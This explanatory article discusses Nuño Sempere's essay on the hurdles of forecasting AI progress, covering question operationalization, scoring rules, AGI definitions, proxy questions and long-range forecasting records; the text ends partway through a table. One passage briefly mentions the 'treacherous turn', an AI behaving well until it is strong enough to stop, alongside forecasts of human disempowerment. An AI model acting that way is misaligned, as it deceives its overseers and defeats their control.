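# Nuño Sempere on the hurdles of using forecasting to understand AI progress

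## The essay and how a forecasting question works

Forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on future events in a form that somebody can later check. One person writes a forecasting question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Other people assign probabilities to it, and a formula scores those probabilities once the answer is known. The modern version grew out of efforts to make American intelligence reports more useful. Its reputation rests largely on the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose work showed that pooled forecasts beat professional analysts with access to classified information. People with top records in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters, a term from Tetlock's research. Websites known as forecasting platforms now collect and score probabilities from anyone who joins. In recent years funders and researchers have applied these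 methods to artificial intelligence, hoping to learn when powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

On 7 November 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay listing reasons why this is harder than it looks. He wrote it with early input from Misha Yagudin, another forecaster. Sempere does most of his forecasting with Samotsvety, a small group that won the CSET-Foretell competition with a score that the blogger Scott Alexander described as about twice as good as the runner-up's. Yagudin has co-written the group's forecasts on nuclear risk. According to his profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Sempere now runs Sentinel, a team that tries to spot large-scale risks early and respond to them. He has also written the Forecasting Newsletter on and off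 since 2020.

Sempere uses the forecasting tools he criticizes, and he kept using them after the essay. A month later, Sempere, Mathers, Yagudin and colleagues (2023), in *Long list of AI questions*, recommended that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy use a large batch of new AI questions in forecasting and research projects. This suggests that Sempere still saw some value in forecasting.

### One question, from drafting to score

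A real question makes the objections easier to follow. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) reports that Christiano gave an 8% chance of this happening by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave 16%.

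The first step was drafting the question, which took some effort. Forecasters call this operationalization, which means replacing a vague idea with a condition that someone can check. The IMO Grand Challenge offered a ready-made version of the question, but its rules required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that a requirement like this could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed. Christiano also tried a sharper version, whether an AI would solve the hardest problem on the exam, and then had to write a rule for identifying that problem. Commenters soon found flaws in the rule, because a program that works mechanically through the algebra can solve some problems that strong teenagers cannot.

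The large platforms have formal procedures for this haggling. On Metaculus, the platform that matters most for AI, volunteer moderators review each proposed question before it opens. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for criteria that leave little room for discretion, and they borrow a test from Tetlock: a genuine clairvoyant should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because the clairvoyant would see everything the AI did and still not know what the questioner counted as a goal.

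Next, people make forecasts, which are then combined. A reader of Christiano's post set up a prediction market on the bet. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* used play money, and one early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. Metaculus asks people for their probabilities directly, without trading, and publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

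One extreme forecast usually moves a median less than a mean. Christiano gave 8%, Yudkowsky gave 16%, and a commenter on the post gave 30%, so the median is 16% and the mean is 18%. If a fourth person gave 99%, the median would rise to 23% and the mean to 38%. Metaculus reports that the combined forecast is often more accurate than every individual forecast in it, because people's errors tend to cancel, provided they don't all lean the same way.

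Somebody then has to make an official ruling on the answer, which is called resolution. The Manifold market would resolve "yes" if either disputant acknowledged that an AI had done it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results, the price jumped to 93%, and the market resolved "yes" after Christiano confirmed. On Metaculus, administrators decide. They can also rule a question Ambiguous, when nobody can establish the facts, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Ambiguous and Annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

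Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and as with contracts, the wording may not match what people wanted to know. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has the open-source condition that Yudkowsky disliked, so the 2025 results did not settle it. Months afterwards it was still unresolved, with a current estimate of August 2026.

The answer to that question is a date, as it is for many AI questions, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. qumeric (2022) asked the equivalent question about the programming contest in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics*. The combined forecast of the 41 forecasters was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

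The last step is the score. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the answer is known, and the best known is the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, a forecaster's overall score is the average of these squared gaps, so lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7 squared). Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 forever.

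The gap is squared so that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, with a belief b and a stated probability p, the expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the only minimum is at p = b.

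A rule with this property is called proper, and rules that look plausible can lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they put on the correct answer. When they predict whether a fair die will land on six, those who honestly say 17% average 0.72 points under that rule, while those who lower their answer to 5% average 0.80.

On the Olympiad bet, Christiano's 8% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% gets 0.71. Both scores are poor, though Yudkowsky's is better. If no AI had won gold, the scores would have been 0.006 and 0.026, with Christiano's slightly better.

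Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and then rescales it to compare a forecaster with chance or with everyone else on the same question. With a logarithmic rule, the difference between two forecasters' scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky had given the true outcome twice Christiano's probability, which earns him one bit, the credit Christiano had promised him in advance. Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit if the outcome had gone the other way. The logarithmic rule also penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

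One bit is little evidence. Christiano remarked that such updates are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. A score starts to distinguish skill from luck only over many resolved questions, and this question took more than three years to resolve.

### The forecasts Sempere had in mind

Sempere opens with four attempts to apply this machinery to AI.

The first is the AI Progress tournament on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. According to Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, it had 111 questions on benchmarks, computing power, publication counts and economic indicators, with horizons (the time from forecast to resolution) of six months to more than six years. Metaculus told entrants in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that some of the questions with the longest horizons would resolve too late to affect the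 prizes, but that these might be the most important ones to answer.

The second is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" that passes four tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

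The third is Samotsvety's own forecasts. In January 2023, the group estimated a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The fourth is a set of scattered questions about short-term technological progress on INFER, another forecasting platform.

### Compared with what?

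Most of the essay lists hurdles: AI questions are hard to define precisely, many resolve too late, skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, and the answers rarely influence a decision. Sempere then asks what else people have used to understand where AI is going, at least within effective altruism, and that comparison makes his view of forecasting more favorable than the hurdles alone would suggest.

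Sempere lists many alternatives to forecasting. They include books such as *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom reasons about very capable agents in the abstract, and Open Philanthropy's reports, some of which model AI progress in detail. He also lists think tanks, from small ones (Epoch, AI Impacts) to large ones (CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the competition that Samotsvety won), and the online debate on LessWrong, where he says people tend to assume that gains in intelligence will be fast and explosive. Another option is deferring to prominent thinkers, among them Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Yudkowsky, which he puts under the heading "intellectuals, ideologues, and cheerleaders". Sempere thinks none of these options seems great as they currently exist. He says forecasting "does OK" and thinks its rivals may have worse faults, particularly the ones closest to punditry.

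He adds two opposing qualifications. He grants that forecasting will do worse than deferring to a brilliant theorist who really does grasp how AI will develop, and he suggests Eric Drexler, "on a good day". This is surely right, but it is almost true by definition. The hard part is knowing beforehand which theorist is brilliant, and a record of scored predictions is one of the few ways to find out.

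The other qualification concerns scenario planning, in which people write out a handful of possible futures and prepare for each. Forecasters can only assign probabilities to possibilities they have thought of, and Sempere suspects that with AI, what actually happens is often not among them. He still thinks it would be a mistake to replace probabilities with scenarios. People who write scenarios could be assuming even more firmly that they know what form events will take, and they may have no way of noticing that all their scenarios are bad. He makes this argument for the sake of discussion and does not claim to have shown that it is true.

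The comparison as a whole is also one experienced forecaster's judgement, and he cites no study that compares the methods. Such a study would be hard to run, because a book like *Superintelligence* contains few statements with a deadline and a number, so there is little to score with the Brier formula. You can count that in forecasting's favour, since a method is worth more if its errors can be detected. But it also means that nobody knows whether forecasting has an advantage, or how large it is.

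The methods also overlap. Hadshar records that some of the XPT's teams, when giving reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, cited Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy and the forecasts of Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead that organisation at the time. A tournament forecast therefore partly summarises the think-tank reports and prominent opinions that Sempere lists as its competitors. If those sources are wrong in the same direction, taking the median of their readers' forecasts will not correct the error.

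The essay seems to have drawn no published replies. Sempere had largely stopped posting on the EA Forum by then, his list of posts there did not include the essay as of January 2026, and the copy on his own site shows no comments. Other forecasters have argued over the same points, most recently in a 2026 dispute over funding that began with a post called *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The best counterarguments to Sempere's objections come from these wider debates and were not written in response to him.

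## Writing a question about AI that can be settled, and settled in time

Misha Yagudin, who helped with the essay, knows of at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI", or AI that matches people in every area. Sempere likes neither of the two ways to ask when it will arrive. The question can leave the term loose, in which case forecasters will have slightly different things in mind, or define it as exactly as possible, which takes a lot of work.

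A loosely defined question spoils the combined forecast. Suppose half the forecasters take "human-level" to mean holding a convincing conversation and give it 80% by 2030, while the other half take it to mean doing every job and give it 10%. The average is 45%, which isn't anyone's probability for either event. Sempere thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions, and because these take a lot of work to write for AI, he calls the topic "a bit of a bad fit". His objection leaves open whether the effort is worthwhile.

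### Terms that are hard to pin down

If you know how many arithmetic operations a dollar buys, and you guess that a company will spend $1 billion on training a model, you can multiply to find how large the training run can be. But the price of computing power is harder to define than it looks. Chips can work with numbers stored in 64, 16 or 8 bits, and they perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. They also multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, which some people count as one operation and others as two.

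Suppose one forecaster assumes 16-bit numbers and counts that step once, while another assumes 8-bit numbers and counts it twice. If halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, their figures for the same chip differ by a factor of four. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, that gap equals four years of progress, even if the forecasters differ only in their definitions.

The dollar amounts are also hard to measure. Sempere gives the example of a company like Inflection, an AI start-up, that raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays them $1 billion for chips and data centres. In effect, the start-up has swapped shares for hardware. The parties could have raised the prices of the chips and the shares to match, which would have changed only the number of operations per dollar.

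"Leading lab" has a different problem because the membership changes. A list of today's leaders becomes outdated when a newcomer overtakes them, and it may leave out important Chinese labs. Sempere's team instead counted any lab that, in the last two years, had performed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. If the largest run used 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁴ would qualify. The rule is deliberately generous, and it depends on good records of the largest runs, which Sempere warns may not be available in future.

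Questions about the share of work that AI has automated are hard to settle because businesses often redesign a job instead of having machines copy it. A restaurant owner who wants to use machines will choose a menu and a style of service that suit them. Sempere compares this to portable music players, which gave people a different way to listen without automating concert halls. If 100 waiters lose their jobs to restaurants where customers order on a screen and collect the food themselves, one forecaster will count 100 automated jobs, and another will point out that nobody has built a machine that waits at tables. They disagree even though both know all the facts, so whoever writes a question about "the percentage of labour automated" has to decide which answer counts.

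Drafting a question more carefully doesn't help much with some concepts. Whether AI "goes well", for example, depends on whether you compare the result with human extinction or with the best future humanity could have had, which is a choice about values.

### How far the wording moves the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) makes a serious attempt to define AGI. The institute surveyed its standing panel, LEAP, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047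 among superforecasters.

Panelists gave those dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80% in both groups. An expert who gave the median answers would therefore put 40% on AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same expert's 75% date would be 2065, which implies an overall probability of 60% by then (0.8 × 0.75). On a straight line between those two points, the overall probability would reach 50% in about 2057.

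The definition also requires AI to meet the standard in every occupation. If AI met it in all but one, the answer would still be "no", though the economy would look very different. Even this careful report has a footnote with another version of the milestone, in which AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It's hard to say which version would come first, because beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks is easier than covering every occupation.

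Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions with quite different tests. The weaker is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its conditions include passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The system must also score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably read more than ten, so it could fail this condition even if it is very good at mathematics. The stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify the machine, and to have enough robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari from instructions.

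In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stricter one. By early December the stricter median had moved to 15 April 2030; a year earlier it had been June 2033. The weaker median had moved by only about six weeks in the year to October, from 17 October 2027.

This is odd, given how much AI improved over that year. The October forecast may explain it, since a quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts, but forecasters seem to be partly predicting when somebody will run the tests and an administrator will accept the result. The Loebner Prize is unlikely to help, since Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous.

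*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the stricter question's definition both too demanding and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote office work and still fail the model car test. But the tests don't cover long projects or original science, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to hold down a remote job.

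Wording can't explain all of the roughly twenty-year gap between the Metaculus date and the LEAP experts' date, because the forecasters were also different people, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts those who are unusually interested in AI. A 2023 survey gives a cleaner comparison, in which a change of wording moved the forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better or more cheaply than people, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the answer was only a 20% chance by 2079. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs reserved for humans, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the question.

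Newer definitions are often narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition sensibly describes what matters, but no company is likely to face that choice, so to settle the question somebody would have to judge what the company would have done.

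### Remedies for vagueness

CSET's report *Future Indices*, which Sempere praises, sets out one remedy. You write several overlapping questions, such as ones that use different definitions of AGI, rather than looking for a single perfect question, and combine the forecasts into an index. A jump in only one forecast is probably due to something peculiar to that question's wording, while a rise in all of them probably means the thing you care about is getting closer.

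An index still needs weights, and choosing them brings back part of the original problem. Suppose three definitions of AGI have probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20% by 2035. Equal weights give an index of 40%. Someone who thinks the first definition is the best and weights them 60:30:10 gets 50%. Neither figure is the probability of any event, so the index is more useful for tracking changes than for its value at any one time.

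Asking several questions about one idea also takes more of forecasters' time. If two dozen forecasters each spend half an hour a week on a question, one question takes 12 hours a week in total and six take 72. Sempere adds that near-identical questions can be dull to forecast, and that an idea like "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous however many questions are asked about it.

Another approach is to write fewer rules and let a person decide. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, for example, resolves "no" if, when the Metaculus question resolves, the market's author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The price stood at 76%. The author can take account of things nobody foresaw when writing the question, which is an advantage over a long horizon. But traders then have to forecast the author's opinion as well as AI, and if serious money were at stake,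 their best research might be to read everything the author had written on the subject.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has objected to the time it takes to make forecasting questions precise. Drawing on his experience of making forecasts about LessWrong's own work, he said that getting five fairly disagreeable people to agree on an operationalization takes too much time to be feasible for large numbers of grants. One reply was that they needn't agree, since each could write a version and people could forecast whichever they liked, which is roughly the CSET method. Habryka has also defended forecasts of AI timelines as highly relevant to many people's decisions, in the comments on Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024).

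His objection seems right for small decisions but weaker for a question that 1,900 people will forecast for years. Extra drafting also has limits, because each clause that closes a loophole makes the rules longer, and very long rules can end up not matching the question's title, which is the part most readers see.

Sempere also suggests collecting more data. Forecasters like to start from base rates and trends, and in 2023 he wanted regular series on the price of computing, the size of models, the value of AI companies, benchmark scores and much else, presented as clearly as Our World in Data presents global development. Much of this now exists. Epoch AI, a research group whose work he praised at the time, publishes databases of AI models with estimates of the computing power used to train them, as well as data on chips, data centres, AI companies and benchmark results. Such records make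 it much easier to apply a rule like Sempere's definition of a leading lab. He also wanted experts to be surveyed on a fixed schedule, and LEAP now questions its panel every month and repeats some questions.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that extrapolating trends works best for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. If AI can't do a task at all, there is no trend to extrapolate. The essay predicts that most of AI's future economic value will come from such tasks, so forecasters who only extrapolate will be too conservative.

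### Questions that resolve too late

Suppose all the drafting goes well. Some of the most important questions still resolve only when the answer has stopped being useful, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity or kill more than 95% of people. In October, Metaculus had a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, with 168 forecasters and a combined forecast of 1%. If the answer is "yes", nobody will be around to work out the scores. So a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% gets her best possible score by answering 0%, because in every world where scores exist, 0% was right. That doesn't prove anyone answered dishonestly, but the scoring gives them no reason to be honest. (Prizes have a related problem, since money may be worth less to the winner after transformative AI.)

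The obvious way round this is a proxy question, which resolves soon and stands in for one that doesn't. People who disagree about the original question should also give different forecasts on a good proxy. Suppose one camp expects catastrophe and another doesn't, but both give a 90% chance that some model will pass a certain test next year. If a model passes, that is no evidence about which camp is right. If the pessimists had said 90% and the optimists 30%, a pass would have tripled the odds in favour of the pessimists' view.

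Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are the most convenient proxies, but they seem to do badly here. In its 2022 tournament, the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that disagreements about AI's impact did not come from different expectations about benchmark progress. Forecasters expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years anyway. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 did tend to forecast faster progress on benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. People can also agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. According to Epoch AI, this is largely why Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the company Mechanize have different timelines.

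One response is to ask about the disputed step directly. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, did this with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how AI progress and society would change under several hypothetical conditions. The pilot was small, but its questions separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about the consequences.

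Proxies outside the laboratory have other weaknesses. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* liked Matthew Barnett's question about when the world's energy consumption will first exceed 130% of every previous year's. The question doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and a world run by machines for their own purposes might well meet that threshold. But the commenter also noted that economic effects probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which may be the most dangerous ones. A forecast of the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer recover control, would be closer to the worry, but people might not notice when it passed.

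Sempere thinks some views about AI have no good proxy, such as the expectation of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Someone can hold this view without any strong opinion about the next few years, so nothing that happens in those years counts against it. He points to the long debates that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, published in late 2021, which didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets. Lifland, commenting under Tereick's announcement, called it "kind of wild" that people in AI safety had found so few questions that divide them. He described the Olympiad bet as only somewhat related to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Sempere doubts that forecasters can do much about this problem except point it out.

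### Forecasting a later forecast

If the event is too far off, you can ask what probability some group will give it next year. This makes sense in theory because, if you trust the group to know everything you know now and more, the probability you expect it to give should equal your own today. If you believed 10% but expected the group to say 30% on average, you would already have a reason to move to 30%.

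For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Under this method, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other forecasters to say 5% scores best by answering 5%. Critics compared it to Keynes's beauty contest, in which the judges win by guessing which faces the other judges will pick. If everybody shares a mistake, the method rewards them for keeping it. The XPT also had a question that, according to Hadshar, depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

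The LEAP question about AGI is also of this type, because it resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Its 80% is a forecast about a future vote. Such numbers are easy to misread. Someone certain that AI progress will be moderate could still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and that 20% would not be a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the report behind its *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error involving a question of this type.

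### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also prompt people to act, and this may make it wrong. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 40% if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point in the published forecast *p* leads to enough precautions to remove half a point of risk. The true risk is then

0.4 − 0.5p

If forecasters publish 40%, the risk falls to 20%, and their forecast was too high. If they publish 20%, people relax and the risk is 30%. The forecast matches the resulting risk only when p = 0.4 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4 / 1.5, or about 27%.

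In this example forecasters could find 27% by trial and error, because each revision halves the distance to it (40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5). If each point of forecast removed 1.5 points of risk, the consistent answer would be 16%, but revisions starting from 20% would swing more and more widely (10, 25, 2.5, 36). There may also be no consistent answer. If a government acts only when the forecast is above 20%, and its action cuts the risk from 40% to 5%, then any forecast above 20% is too high and any other is too low.

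The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty here, because its usual guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. With the risk at 0.4 − 0.5p, the expected score is 0.4 − 1.3p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 32.5%. A single influential forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by announcing 32.5%, even though the true risk after the announcement would be about 24%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the disaster less likely, and outcomes closer to certain are easier to score well on.

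A question could instead be about the risk *if nobody acts*, which is often what a government wants to know. In the example, the answer is 40%. But once people act, the condition is false and the question can't be resolved. If no disaster follows, that fits equally well with a 40% forecast that prompted good precautions and with one that should have been 4%. Keeping only the cases in which nobody acted would make the risk of inaction look lower than it is, because people are most likely to do nothing when the danger looks small.

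## Whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to the long run

The most important questions about AI resolve too late for anyone to use scores on them to decide whose answers to trust. The usual substitute is to find people who did well on questions that have already resolved and ask them about the distant future. This works only if people who are good at forecasting the next year are also good at forecasting the next few decades, and Sempere gives several reasons to doubt that they are.

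Feedback on long-term forecasts is much slower. In ten years, a forecaster can guess, check and adjust forty times if her questions resolve in three months, but only once if they take ten years. Some people practise on past events whose outcomes they don't know, but Sempere calls such shortcuts imperfect.

Forecasters may also learn the wrong habits from short-term questions. Most things that could happen in the next three months don't, so good forecasters learn to expect little change. This could be a bad rule over decades, and it is hard to unlearn if they can't tell where the intuition came from. A possible example is in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which compares estimates of how fast spending on AI training would grow. Superforecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, expected 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Annual growth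 rates of 11% and 34% give totals only a fifth apart after one year, but after ten years spending has risen nearly 3-fold in one case and 19-fold in the other.

Sempere also points out that the answer depends on which good forecasters you ask. Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, while the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that it exists. These are different questions, and according to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the two groups' forecasts are hard to compare directly, though the gap is large enough to suggest a real disagreement. Both groups have excellent records, so a funder's choice of which "top forecasters" to hire may also determine the answer it gets.

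Some short-term forecasting skill surely carries over to the long run, such as checking base rates and doing the arithmetic properly. It is unclear how much carries over, and whether it is enough to forecast a field that changes as fast as AI.

### A catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance

Sempere imagines a world in which a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so one takes 50 years on average to occur. At that point, he writes, people who kept saying 2% will have a worse record than people who said roughly 0%.

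He is right that in years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 0% scores better than one who said 2%. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecaster's penalty is 0.0004 (0.02 squared) in each such year, while the 0% forecaster has no penalty. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the chance that ten years pass without one is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so a ten-year record will usually favour the 0% forecaster.

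But Sempere's claim holds only until the catastrophe happens and is scored. In that year, the 2% forecaster scores 0.9604 and the 0% forecaster scores 1, so she gains 0.0396 on him, enough to offset her losses from 99 quiet years. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, she is 0.0196 behind beforehand and 0.02 ahead afterwards. She takes the lead if the first catastrophe comes within the first 99 years, which has an 86% chance of happening.

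That is less reassuring than it sounds, because people choose forecasters before the catastrophe. More questions would help. If there were twenty unrelated catastrophes, each with a 2% yearly chance, there would be 200 forecasts to score after ten years, and the honest forecaster would have about a 76% chance of being ahead. But the catastrophes people fear from AI are few and related.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the chance 34 people gave in 1997 that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear proliferation put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of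 0.85 against 0.73.

Tetlock and his co-authors recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. If one forecaster says 2% and another says 0.1%, they lose 3.9 and 6.9 points respectively if the event happens. This gives forecasters a better reason to take small risks seriously, but the one who said 0.1% is still ahead until the event happens.

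### The long-range record

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years out. Sempere contrasts this with the 2023 study, in which he says experts forecasting 25 years ahead got a Brier score of 0.07, which "isn't terrible".

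The study used forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The 25-year Brier scores were:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
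| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All forecasters | 0.07 | 0.15 |

So the 0.07 is the score for all the forecasters on the nuclear questions. The experts scored 0.05, which is better than Sempere says. The study's scores run from 0 to 1 and use the same formula as the examples above. Some other papers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so you can't always compare figures from different papers.

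A low score isn't necessarily impressive either. If events of some kind happen 5% of the time, a person who always says 5% will average

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

without knowing anything about individual cases. On such questions 0.07 would be a bad score. In the study, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions came out "yes", or 12%, so always saying 12% gets about 0.10. The experts halved that, and the comparison was tough on them, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known what the base rate would turn out to be.

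This is evidence against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is hopeless, but the study was small. Only three countries changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Experts did no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues discuss the suggestion that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. Building a bomb takes a known set of materials and a government that wants one, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. On this view, forecasts of how much computing power AI companies will have seem more promising than forecasts of what society will do with AI.

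The study provides some evidence that short-term skill carries over. The nuclear experts were slightly ahead at 5 years and further ahead at 25. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and "no change" was the right answer to 88% of the 25-year nuclear questions, so forecasters with the habit that worries Sempere would have done fairly well.

There isn't much other evidence. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Sempere also quotes the blogger Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists. Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything did badly, while the more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. If that holds for AI, knowing a lot about AI may matter more than a good record of forecasting elections and wars.

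### AI forecasts that have resolved

Three sets of AI forecasts now have enough resolved questions to be useful, though none has been scored over a horizon much longer than three years.

The oldest is the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved clearly, and Prieto checked where each true answer fell within the range Metaculus had forecast. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators. These errors cancelled out, so an analysis that pooled all the questions would have found no bias.

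The combined forecast did only a little better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Its average score was 0.70 bits, so it typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would. The average for comparable Metaculus questions was 2.17 bits, or 4.5 times. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that the comparison was a bit unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. He found no sign that accuracy fell with longer horizons, but he compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years.

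By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Its forecasters had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so more than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
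|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

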